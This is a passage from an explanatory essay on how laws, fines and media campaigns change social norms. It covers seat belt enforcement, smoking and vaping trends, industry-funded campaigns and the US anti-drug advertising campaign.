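| Full programme (10 states) | 6 to 33 cents | 68.5% | 77.1% | +8.6 |
| Limited advertising (4 states) | 2 to 6 cents | 70.3% | 73.0% | +2.7 |
| No paid advertising (4 states) | none | 77.2% | 77.7% | +0.5 |

Advertising the checks seems to have mattered more than the number of tickets. In Indiana, police wrote 40 tickets for every 10,000 residents, and belt use rose by 3.0 points. In Vermont, police wrote 21, and belt use rose by 18.7 points. New York, in the group without paid advertising, had one of the highest ticketing rates, and its belt use rose by 4.5 points.

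However, the advertisements did little by themselves. The full programme began with news coverage, followed by paid advertisements and then police checks. Observers took measurements at each stage, and the largest gains came after the checks began. This is close to what Robertson and colleagues would have predicted, and it may help to explain why the successful drunk-driving advertisements that Elder and colleagues reviewed mostly ran in places with strict policing.

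The evaluation did not randomly assign states to groups, and the states without advertising started at 77.2%, which left them less room to improve. The average also gives Vermont the same weight as Florida. Without Vermont and West Virginia, the other eight states in the full programme gained about 6.5 points on average, still well above the other groups.

The Click It or Ticket slogan is a threat of police enforcement and makes no appeal to what other people do or approve of, so the campaign is not a norm campaign in the strict sense. It may still have changed the descriptive norm, because passengers can see whether the driver buckles up.

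American states also differ in how police may enforce seat belt laws. Thirty-five states and the District of Columbia have primary laws, which let an officer stop a car just because someone in it is not wearing a belt. Most of the others have secondary laws, which require the officer to stop the car for something else first, such as an expired licence plate. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), 91.9% of people in front seats wore belts in the states with primary laws, compared with 88.7% elsewhere. The national rate was 91.3%.

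The gap is only about three points, so the margins of error overlap, and states that choose primary laws may differ in other ways. The national rate is also probably close to the year's peak, because observers count belts in daylight in early June, right after the annual Click It or Ticket campaign.

People who still don't wear seat belts are at far greater risk. The National Safety Council reports that people without restraints made up 48.4% of deaths in 2024, when 91.2% of people in front seats wore belts. Some of the difference comes from the protection belts give, and some probably from who the unbelted are and when they drive. In 1979, NHTSA's planners described "confirmed non-users" who said that nothing the government or the carmakers did would make them buckle up. That group turned out to be much smaller than the share of Americans who went unbelted at the time.

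### Laws that people will not help to enforce

Belt laws succeeded although they conflicted with what most Americans did. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, offer a theory of why many other laws in that position fail. Their model concerns laws that rely on ordinary people to report offenders. Each person has a preferred level of some harmful behaviour, such as hiding income from the tax office, and chooses how much of it to do before meeting a partner at random. Leaving aside fines and the harm that other people's behaviour does to her, a person wants to keep this cost low:

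a(B − θ)² + (1 − a)(B − P)²

Here B is what she does, θ (theta) is what she would prefer to do and P is what her partner does. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own preference rather than to matching her partner. Mismatches cause problems. For example, if two firms hide different shares of the same sale, their accounts will disagree.

The law sets an upper limit on the behaviour. A person who has stayed within the limit can report a partner who has exceeded it, and the partner must then reduce their behaviour to the limit and pay a fine. People who have broken the law themselves cannot report anyone, because the investigation would expose them too.

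Suppose that the police detect nothing on their own, and take a person who would like to exceed the limit. If her partner is law-abiding, the partner reports her, so she ends up at the limit anyway and has to pay the fine F. If her partner is also a law-breaker, nobody reports her and she enjoys a gain g. When a share s of people obey the law, she does better by breaking it if

(1 − s) × g > s × F

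Suppose the fine is 100 and the law is so strict that a person would gain 60 by getting away with breaking it. If 80% of people obey, her expected gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12 and her expected fine is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so she obeys. If only 30% obey, her expected gain is 0.7 × 60 = 42 and her expected fine is 30, so she breaks the law, and one fewer person can report others. If the government then relaxes the limit until it is closer to what she would do anyway, and the gain from getting away with it falls to 30, her expected gain is 21 even with only 30% obeying. Her expected fine is still 30, so she obeys and can report others.

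Everybody may therefore obey a strict law, or a large part of the population may ignore it, depending on what people expect of one another. Acemoglu and Jackson also find that higher fines reduce the number of law-breakers but make those who remain break the law by more, because they now expect to deal only with the most determined offenders.

In a version of the model with successive generations, the speed of change affects whether people obey. If a government suddenly imposes a limit far below what people do, everyone in the next generation breaks it at first. The older generation could report them but prefers not to, since that would force its younger partners to behave very differently from itself. If the government lowers the limit to the same level in small steps, each generation is willing to comply, and everyone can end up obeying. Acemoglu and Jackson prove this only for societies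 where the police detect few violations and people care mostly about matching their partners.

Seat belts do not fit these conditions well. People rarely report other drivers for not wearing a belt, and rarely need to, because police can see the offence through the windscreen. This is probably a large part of why a law could move so far ahead of behaviour and still work. Some states did begin with a secondary law and move to a primary one years later, but this strengthened enforcement of a fixed rule, whereas the gradual approach tightens the rule itself. The model is more useful where the authorities cannot see the behaviour.

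### Fines that weaken a norm

A penalty can also damage a norm that was already working. In the best-known example, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when they were late. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels, just under $3, for arriving ten or more minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The averages below come from the figures for each centre.

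| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled lateness, and parents did not return to their old behaviour when it was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and that the fine made it a service they could buy. They also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. The contract had never specified what happened to parents who were often late, so some may have feared that the centre would expel their child, until they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels.

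In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), the same researchers repeated the experiment in ten centres. Lateness again rose under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. This time they had records for each family, and the increase was greater among those who had often been late before.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues found the opposite. They described a similar situation to people online and asked how they would behave, and people predicted less lateness when there was a fine. I give this less weight than what parents in Haifa actually did, since people may not foresee how a fine will change their feelings about being late.

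Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, offers a stronger counterexample. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that it began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Parents helped design the scheme, and the town explained it by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than by its cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study cannot show which of these features mattered, because the town introduced them all at once and there was no comparison town.

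The Haifa day-care result probably has little bearing on the first belt laws. A fine can replace a sense of obligation only where people feel one, and few unbelted Americans in 1984 thought they owed it to anyone to buckle up. Belt use rose under the new laws, even though drivers could have treated a small fine as the price of driving unbelted. The Haifa result is more relevant to behaviour that people already restrain out of consideration for others.

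### When a law changes what people think of an act

A law may also influence people who do not expect to pay a fine. Legal scholars call this its expressive function. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) models a law as a signal of what a society values. In their model, a harsh penalty can backfire because it may suggest that few people would do the right thing willingly.

Testing whether laws change norms is difficult because norms also change laws. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, addressed this problem by comparing how people judge behavior just below and just above legal limits. Driving with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.079% is almost exactly as dangerous as driving at 0.081%. If the legal limit is 0.08% and people consider driving at 0.081% much worse, the law must be responsible for the difference.

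Lane and colleagues ran experiments with about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. Participants read short descriptions of acts just inside or just outside a legal limit and judged how socially appropriate each was. In one version they earned money by matching the most common judgement, which rewarded them for reporting the norm rather than their private opinion. A 2021 version of the paper reports clear jumps at the legal limit for sex with minors, selling alcohol to minors and bringing undeclared cash into a country, but weak effects or none for drink-driving and speeding. Arbitrary limits with no legal meaning produced no jump. A later experiment with about 4,000 people, reported in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023), also found that laws affect norms, with little difference by gender or race.

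Lane and colleagues think laws affect norms more when people see the offence as deliberate and likely to be detected. A driver may not know that she is slightly over the alcohol limit, but someone who doesn't wear a seat belt has clearly chosen not to, and any passenger or police officer can see it. By this reasoning, a seat belt law should have a fairly strong effect on the norm, but their method can't test this directly because it relies on numerical limits, which seat belt laws don't have.

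Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 Americans five times around the Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. After the ruling, people thought other Americans had become more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, according to *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article in Behavioral Scientist by members of the team.

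The survey had no comparison group, since everyone heard about the ruling, and the news coverage could have changed perceptions as much as the decision did. The researchers had also run a controlled experiment before the ruling. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms* reports that more than 1,600 people read different versions of an article about the case, one of which predicted a ruling in favour of gay marriage. Reading that prediction shifted both perceived norms and personal attitudes.

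A national ruling may not have the same effect everywhere. The psychologist Eric Hehman and colleagues studied anti-gay bias as individual US states legalised same-sex marriage. According to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.*, bias fell more sharply in states that had passed the law themselves, but rose in the remaining states after the Supreme Court imposed the change. Acemoglu and Jackson would expect a law to meet more resistance where it is further from local norms, although their model is about obedience and these results concern attitudes.

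Hardly anyone can judge how many strangers support same-sex marriage, so a court ruling is a useful clue to public opinion. But drivers can see whether others wear seat belts, and they learn the norm mainly from each other. A belt law therefore probably changed perceptions mostly by changing behaviour first, as police checks got enough people to buckle up that it began to look ordinary.

The most direct evidence on belts comes from a 2011 study by the legal scholar Maggie Wittlin, which Lane and colleagues summarise. She found that penalties alone could not explain the differences in belt use between American states, and that when one state passed a belt law, use also changed in neighbouring states. People in those neighbours faced no new fine, so something other than punishment must have influenced them, though Wittlin did not measure norms. New Hampshire still has no belt law for adults,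 and its belt use is among the lowest in the country. Even so, roughly seven in ten people there wore belts in recent surveys, about five times the national rate in 1979.

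## Smoking

Most Americans began to wear seat belts only after states required it, but smoking has declined for sixty years even though almost no government has made it illegal. In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). By 2025, 9.1% did, according to federal health survey results in *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026). In the UK, the share of adults who smoke fell from 20.2% in 2011 to 9.8% in 2025, and among people aged 18 to 24 it fell from 25.7% to 7.2%, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2026).

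In the 1960s people smoked at their desks, on aeroplanes and in hospital wards, and hosts put out ashtrays for guests. Those manners have changed, but most American students in their final year of school already disapproved of heavy smoking in 1975. That year 67.5% of them disapproved of smoking a pack or more a day, and more than a third had smoked in the past month, according to Monitoring the Future (2023), a long-running survey of American school students. The share who disapproved was only about five points higher in 1990. By 2024 it had reached 88%, compared with 68% for regular marijuana use, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Personal Disapproval of Drug Use Among 12th Graders in the US*. These figures record students' own views, not the norm they perceived.

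### Separating the causes

In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. The share of adults who smoked fell to about a third by 1980 and a quarter by 1990. Health information probably started the decline, but the whole country heard the news at once, so its effect is hard to measure.

From 1967, American broadcasters that ran cigarette commercials had to give free airtime to anti-smoking ones, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% in three years. In January 1971, a ban on cigarette commercials took effect and the free airtime ended with it. Consumption per adult then rose for three years. This suggests that the anti-smoking commercials reduced smoking more than the ban did. But the evidence is only a few national figures, and many states were raising cigarette taxes in the late 1960s, which could explain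 some of the earlier decline.

Marketing limits and a tax increase coincided again in 2009, when Congress restricted how companies could promote cigarettes and the federal tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack. *Patterns in first and daily cigarette initiation among youth and young adults* followed young Americans from 2002 to 2015 and found that, after 2009, the rate of taking up smoking in every age group either began to fall or fell faster than before. This pattern makes a national cause likely, but it cannot show how much of the change came from the tax and how much from the marketing rules.

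The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a whole programme concerns California, where voters approved Proposition 99 in 1988. It added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and paid for anti-smoking education from January 1989. Mendez points out in *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata* that comparing sales before and after would credit the programme with a decline already happening nationwide. Comparing California with the other states' average is not much better, because smoking in California had been following a different path for years.

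Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010), built an artificial California from a weighted average of other states. They left out states that had run large tobacco-control programmes or raised their cigarette taxes sharply. They chose the weights to match the real California before 1988 on cigarette sales, prices, income and a few other measures, and Utah and Nevada made up more than half of the average. Sales in the artificial California after 1988 show roughly what sales in the real one would have been without Proposition 99.

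By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in its artificial twin. From 1989 to 2000 the gap averaged almost 20 packs, or about a quarter of sales. As a check, Abadie and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the other 38 states, as if it had passed the law. No other state's gap from 1989 on was as large relative to its gap before 1989.

The size of the effect depends somewhat on the method. Mendez's *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata* explains a newer technique that also gives more weight to the earlier years that most resemble the later ones. Dmitry Arkhangelsky and the other economists who devised it used the same data and estimated an average fall of about 16 packs, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate. The data measure cigarette sales, not smoking, so they miss packs that Californians bought across the state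 line to avoid the tax.

Proposition 99 combined a tax with a campaign, and the comparison measures their joint effect. A rough calculation suggests that the tax accounts for about a third of the 25% fall that Abadie and colleagues estimated. A pack cost a little over a dollar in 1988, so the tax raised the price by about a fifth. Economists usually find that a 10% price rise cuts cigarette purchases by about 4%, which implies a fall of about 8%. The rest could come from the education campaign, from the many Californian cities that restricted smoking in the same years, or from smokers buying cigarettes outside the state. Even so, California provides better evidence that a campaign may add something to a price rise than any of the drunk-driving statistics do, because the comparison removes the national trend.

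### Harm to other people

As long as people thought that smokers harmed only themselves, smokers could tell critics to mind their own business. Non-smokers still complained about the smell, and Minnesota restricted smoking in public places as early as 1975. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm working for the tobacco industry, warned its clients that public concern about secondhand smoke was the most dangerous threat the industry had yet faced.

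Evidence linking second-hand smoke to disease came soon afterwards. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study that had followed more than 90,000 non-smoking wives for 14 years. Those whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer about twice as often as those whose husbands did not smoke. Tobacco companies attacked the study, but other studies found similar results, and in 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. The United States banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990.

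FOX 10 Phoenix's *Cigarette smoking rates in US hit historic low among adults* (2026) repeats a government estimate that smoking and second-hand smoke together kill more than 480,000 Americans a year. Second-hand smoke accounts for fewer than a tenth of these deaths, but it mattered much more to the norm against smoking than that share suggests, because it gave flight attendants, office workers and bar staff a right to object. Smoke-free rules also only required smokers to go outside, so nobody had to argue that adults should quit.

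People with good reason to object may not do so. *Smoking and Social Interaction*, a discussion paper from the Helsinki Center of Economic Research, models non-smokers who put up with smoke without complaint, even though it bothers them more than the company is worth. Social norms make asking a smoker to stop more awkward than staying, and a smoke-free rule removes the need to ask.

Rules may also change behaviour in places they do not cover. *On Social Norms* (Nyborg and Rege, 2003) models smokers who choose whether to be considerate, for example by going outside to smoke at a dinner in someone's home. This is inconvenient but earns the approval of non-smokers. The key assumption is that non-smokers disapprove more strongly of smoke when they are less used to it.

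A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let e be the share of a non-smoker's encounters with smokers in which she has to breathe smoke. Suppose her disapproval is worth 10 × (1 − e) to a smoker, and going outside costs him 4. He goes outside if

10 × (1 − e) > 4

which is true when e is below 0.6. At first smokers light up everywhere, so e is 1, nobody minds and nobody goes outside. Then a law bans smoking in workplaces and on public transport, where half of the encounters happen. Now e is 0.5, disapproval rises to 5, and smokers start going outside in private homes too, although the law says nothing about homes. As they do, e falls further and disapproval grows, until lighting up at a dinner table seems outrageous.

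If the law had covered only a quarter of encounters, e would have been 0.75 and disapproval 2.5, which is too weak to change anything at home. So the law has to push exposure past a tipping point. After that, the government could repeal the law and smokers would still go outside, because non-smokers would no longer be used to smoke. *The evolution of considerate smoking behavior*, an earlier version of the paper, states this result explicitly. Every smoker becomes considerate in that version, compared with a large share in the 2003 version.

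The opposite happened at the Haifa day-care centres, where a fine for late pickup weakened parents' consideration for the teachers. The difference may be that the fine put a price on lateness for the parents who were late, while a smoke-free rule changes what non-smokers will tolerate.

Nyborg and Rege find that norms about considerate smoking changed in Norway after the country tightened its smoking law in 1988. This fits the model, but evidence about second-hand smoke was spreading at the same time and could have produced the same change without the law. A related paper, *The Impact of Public Policy on Social and Moral Norms*, adds that a policy's effects may depend on whether people act for others' approval or because they have come to feel responsible themselves. Smokers who feel responsible might go outside even when no one is there to disapprove.

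### The "truth" campaign

Teenagers who smoke to look independent may not be put off by disapproval from adults. The American campaign "truth" presented smoking as something tobacco companies had manipulated teenagers into doing, and its commercials avoided telling anyone not to smoke. It began in Florida in 1998 and went national in 2000 under the American Legacy Foundation, which was created by the 1998 settlement between tobacco companies and 46 states. In its best-known commercial, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking.

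Like the Harlem skeleton posters that Sunstein described, the campaign tried to change what people infer about someone who smokes. It may also have corrected perceptions of a descriptive norm. According to Newswise, which publishes universities' research announcements, teenagers who had seen the campaign had more accurate beliefs about how many of their peers smoked.

The campaign reached some places much more than others, and researchers used the differences to estimate its effect. Advertisers measure exposure in gross rating points, which are the percentage of the audience that an advertisement reaches multiplied by the number of times it reaches them. At 10,000 points, the average teenager has had 100 chances to see a commercial. *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between "truth" antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) combined the point totals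 for each of the country's 210 television markets with surveys of about 50,000 school students a year from 1997 to 2002. If the campaign worked, smoking should have fallen fastest where students had seen the most of it.

According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database that rates prevention programmes, students in markets with more exposure to the campaign were less likely to have smoked in the past month (odds ratio 0.78). The analysis controlled for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, and differences in income and education between markets. There was little effect in spring 2000, a few months after the launch, but a clear one by 2001.

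Between 1999 and 2002, the share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0%. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that it would have been 19.6% without the campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. Other causes explain the rest. Youth smoking was already declining before the campaign, and cigarette companies had raised their prices sharply after the settlement. The estimate is imprecise, because the odds ratio only just passed the usual 5% test for statistical significance. The true effect could be anything from very small to about twice the estimate.

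In 2009 Farrelly and colleagues published a second study, which followed 8,904 people, aged 12 to 17 at the start, through annual interviews from 1997 to 2004. Each additional 10,000 points of exposure reduced the risk of starting to smoke by 20%, and the statistical evidence was much stronger this time (p = 0.001). Among 20-year-olds who had not smoked before, 6.8% started that year, compared with an estimated 8.5% without the campaign. The researchers estimated that over four years the campaign prevented more than 450,000 young people from starting.

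Both studies assume that nothing else made smoking fall faster in the markets with more exposure. Teenagers in those markets may have watched different programmes or had other reasons to give up, and the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured. An earlier conference version of the first study (by Healton, Farrelly and colleagues) lists Cheryl Healton, a co-author of the 2005 paper, as president of the foundation that ran the campaign. Her role does not make the finding wrong, but independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

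Later evidence suggests that the effect fades. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, using data from 2002 to 2017, found that exposure in the last year of school made no difference to whether people started smoking at 19 or 20. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) studied Florida after the state ended its own campaign. Youth smoking kept falling until 2004, but by 2006 it had risen among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so other changes in Florida could explain the rise. Still, a norm that depends on advertising probably needs continued advertising for each new group of teenagers.

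A campaign may not need the theme of manipulation to prevent smoking. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, began a youth campaign called "The Real Cost", which was mostly about the consequences of smoking. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) followed 5,185 young people and found that those with more exposure to the campaign were less likely to start smoking.

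### Campaigns paid for by tobacco companies

Tobacco companies also ran campaigns against youth smoking. Philip Morris began "Think. Don't Smoke" in 1998, in which wholesome teenagers gave their reasons for not smoking, and later urged parents to talk to their children. Lorillard used the slogan "Tobacco is whacko if you're a teen", which discouraged tobacco use only among teenagers.

*Getting to the truth* (2002), also led by Farrelly, compared "truth" with Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" through telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds before "truth" began and ten months later. Those who had seen "truth" held stronger anti-tobacco views. Those who had seen the Philip Morris campaign generally did not, and they were more open to smoking. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* followed young people over time and found a similar contrast. Among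 those at high risk of smoking, the odds of rejecting the idea that young smokers have more friends were 42% higher for those who remembered "truth" well than for those who barely remembered it. Remembering "Think. Don't Smoke" made almost no difference to attitudes and was associated with stronger intentions to smoke.

People who remember an advertisement may differ from those who don't, so these comparisons are open to question. Melanie Wakefield and colleagues avoided the problem in 2006 by using television ratings from different media markets, as the 2005 study of "truth" had. Tobacco companies' advertisements for young people had almost no relation to smoking, but their advertisements for parents looked harmful. Among students aged about 15 to 18, each additional viewing of the advertisements for parents was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month, weaker beliefs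 about harm and stronger approval of smoking.

The 12% is probably too high an estimate of one commercial's effect. At that rate, ten viewings would triple the odds of smoking, which is hard to believe of any advertisement. Other differences between the markets may explain part of the association. It is safer to conclude that several studies looked for a benefit from the companies' campaigns and found none.

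Tobacco companies had little reason to want an effective anti-smoking campaign. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* quotes Wakefield and colleagues on the court testimony of Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth prevention programmes. She admitted that the aim was to delay smoking until 18. A message that smoking is for adults may make it more attractive to a 16-year-old who wants to seem grown up.

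Industry money by itself was not the problem. Tobacco companies also paid for "truth", through the settlement, but they did not choose its message, and Lorillard sued the foundation that ran the campaign for vilifying it and lost. The designated-driver campaign met no such opposition because it did not ask most people to drink less. A company can sincerely support a norm about how people use its product, but it is unlikely to pay for an effective norm against using it. An industry-funded campaign can therefore be judged by who chose the message, whether success would reduce the company's sales, and whether outsiders can measure the results.

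### The people who still smoke

Denormalisation has worked unevenly. People with more education gave up first, and those who still smoke are disproportionately poor. *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (Office for National Statistics, 2025) reports that 18.8% of people in routine and manual jobs smoked in 2024, compared with 6.5% of managers and professionals. The rate was 25.5% among adults without qualifications and 5.1% among graduates. In the United States, *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) found that 15.8% of people on low incomes smoked, compared with 5.6% of those on high incomes. In New Zealand, *Smoking and vaping* (Ministry of Health, 2026) reports that 13.9% of Māori smoked daily, compared with 5.1% of people of European and other backgrounds.

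For many smokers, then, the local norm differs from the national one. Someone whose friends and workmates smoke gets disapproval from doctors, employers and strangers, but has few people nearby whose example would make it easier to quit. Data like Wakefield's and Farrelly's, averaged over a whole television market, would not show this.

In 2008 the public health ethicist Ronald Bayer questioned the view, held by many in his field since the AIDS epidemic, that stigma always damages health. He argued that making smoking shameful might be justified if it led people to quit and so prevented early deaths, although the burden would fall mainly on poor people. The legal scholar Scott Burris replied that deliberately stigmatising people is cruel, and that governments should not do it even when it works. Some evidence also suggests that stigma can backfire. Jennifer Stuber and Sandro Galea found that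 New Yorkers who felt more stigma as smokers were more likely to hide their smoking from a doctor, who might have helped them quit.

Defenders of denormalisation answer that the diseases also fall mainly on poor people, so leaving smoking alone would not be kind to them. They add that most smokers want to stop, and in Britain 56.2% said in 2024 that they intended to. A campaign can also direct its disapproval at tobacco companies, as "truth" did. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a systematic review, describes a study in which young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry had twice the odds of believing that companies deny cigarettes are addictive.

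Much of the dispute is about whether contempt for smokers reduces smoking beyond what taxes, smoke-free rules and help with quitting achieve. Bayer's argument holds only if it does, and studies like the one in California cannot separate its effect from theirs. Nyborg and Rege's model does rely on disapproval, but only of smoking near other people, which a smoker can avoid by stepping outside. Smokers can escape disapproval of themselves as people only by quitting, and many have tried and failed.

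### E-cigarettes

Anti-smoking campaigns had spent decades attaching disapproval to tar, ash, bad breath and secondhand smoke. E-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine, produce little or none of these. In 2017, 11% of American 12th-graders had vaped nicotine in the past month and 9.7% had smoked cigarettes, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Survey Shows Youth Cigarette Smoking Continues to Fall*. By 2018, the vaping figure was 21%. The University of Michigan's *National Adolescent Drug Trends in 2018* called the rise in vaping the largest for any substance among adolescents in the survey's 43 years.

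Disapproval of smoking was close to its highest among these teenagers, and their cigarette smoking kept falling. The norm seems to have applied to cigarettes and not to nicotine or addiction. That only partly explains why they vaped, since sweet flavours, heavy marketing and devices that were easy to hide also helped. Vaping also weakened the argument that had won smoke-free rules, because bystanders breathe in much less from a vape than from a cigarette.

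Youth vaping has since fallen. Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth* reports that 20% of American middle and high school students used e-cigarettes in 2019 and 6% in 2024. The FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* results for 2025 put e-cigarette use at 5.2% and cigarette use at 1.4%. The United States raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019 and restricted flavoured cartridges soon afterwards, and then the pandemic closed schools. The FDA had also extended its campaign "The Real Cost" to vaping. MacMonegle, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a National Campaign on Youth Beliefs and Perceptions*, found that young people who reported seeing more of the campaign's advertisements were more likely to believe its claims about harm. The study didn't measure vaping, so how much the campaign contributed to the fall is unknown.

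Nicotine pouches are already following e-cigarettes. Users place them under the lip, and they produce no smoke or vapour. Glantz (2026), in *2025 NYTS highlights problems with FDA's permissive policy toward e-cigarettes*, calculated that pouch use among American students doubled between 2021 and 2025. The FDA stresses that use is still low, at 1.7%, and did not rise in the last year.

Among adults, vaping now rivals or exceeds smoking in several countries.

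| Country | Smoking | Vaping |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 9.8% | 9.9% (Great Britain only) |
| New Zealand, 2025/26 | 5.9% (daily) | 11.2% (daily) |

The surveys use different definitions and age groups, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The national totals also hide large differences by age. In 2024, 14.8% of Americans aged 18 to 24 vaped and only 3.4% smoked.

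Adults who would otherwise smoke benefit from switching to vaping, which is much less harmful. *Use of Vapes Among Adults in Great Britain 2026* (2026), from the British anti-smoking charity ASH, finds that 60% of adult vapers are ex-smokers and 32% still smoke. But 52% of adult smokers believe that vaping is at least as harmful as smoking. Disapproval of cigarettes may therefore have spread to vaping among smokers, who have the most to gain from it, though it did not among teenagers with no reason to start.

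British law now treats tobacco and vapes differently. Xinhua's *Smoking rate in Britain falls to record low* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born in 2009 or later, however old they are. This group will still be able to buy vapes once they turn 18.

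## Drug, drinking and abstinence campaigns that failed

While "truth" was running, the US government paid for a much larger campaign against illegal drugs. Congress gave the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign over $1.2 billion between 1998 and 2004, according to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). The campaign aimed to persuade people aged 9 to 18 to refuse drugs and occasional users to stop.

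### Anti-drug advertising

The campaign bought enough television, radio and other advertising for the average young person to see or hear two and a half ads a week. Some ads showed ways to refuse drugs, some showed the appeal of a life without them, and others showed the harm drugs do, for example to schoolwork. From 2001, the ads named something a teenager might love, such as soccer, followed by the slogan "My Anti-Drug".

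Congress ordered an evaluation, in which interviewers visited 8,117 young people at home and returned up to three times. In the last round, which ended in June 2004, 5,126 took part. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reported the main results for those aged 12½ to 18. Interviewers played recent advertisements on a laptop and asked how often the young person had seen or heard each one. The researchers then checked whether those who remembered more of them thought or behaved differently in the next round, a year or more later. They adjusted for many other differences, including school results, taste for risk and parents' drug use.

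The campaign reached its audience, since more than 94% remembered at least one anti-drug message a month. But marijuana use was about the same in 2004 as in 2000, and non-users who had seen more advertisements were no more opposed to the drug than those who had seen fewer. By the next survey round, those who had seen more were, if anything, less opposed. The table gives figures from the official report, Orwin, Cadell and colleagues (2006), *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign*. It covers young people who had never used marijuana when asked how many of the campaign's television advertisements they remembered.

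| At the next interview | Under 1 a month | 1 to 3 | 4 to 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought few of their peers used marijuana regularly | 62.7% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| Score for disapproval by parents and friends | 104 | 89 | 84 | 85 |
| Would definitely not use it in the next year | 83.0% | 77.8% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Had started using it | 10.4% | 12.2% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

The first row measures a descriptive norm and the second an injunctive one. Both were weaker among those who had seen more advertisements, and these differences were statistically significant, but those in the last two rows were not. The fall in intentions was significant on a broader measure of exposure that counted all anti-drug advertising. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009), a summary for policymakers, reports figures of 82.3% among those with the least exposure and 78.4% among those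 with the most.

Orwin and colleagues suggest that the campaign's advertisements may have weakened the norm against marijuana by unintentionally making its use seem common. An advertisement that teaches a 13-year-old to refuse a joint implies that somebody will offer her one, and a billion dollars' worth of such advertisements implies that it happens all the time. The planners had intended to say that most young people do not use drugs, but very few of the advertisements did. Among non-users who thought that at least some of their peers smoked marijuana regularly, 21% started within about a year, compared with 9% of those who thought that few or none did. Some in the first group were no doubt right about their friends and could get the drug more easily, so the belief itself may explain only part of that gap.

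The evidence that the campaign did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. In every row of the table, nearly all of the difference is between people who remembered almost no advertisements and everybody else. People who remembered 12 a month did no worse than people who remembered two. If repeated exposure caused the harm, the figures should get steadily worse as exposure rises. They do not, so the least exposed group may have been unusual in some way the researchers did not measure. Hornik and colleagues also ran many comparisons, and most showed no effect in either direction.

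The lack of any benefit is harder to dismiss. Hornik and Jacobsohn note that the campaign added about a minute a week to what young people already heard about drugs from teachers, parents and the news. After reviewing the evaluation for Congress, GAO advised limiting funding until the campaign could show results, and the campaign's budget fell from about $100 million in 2007 to $60 million in 2008.

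### D.A.R.E.

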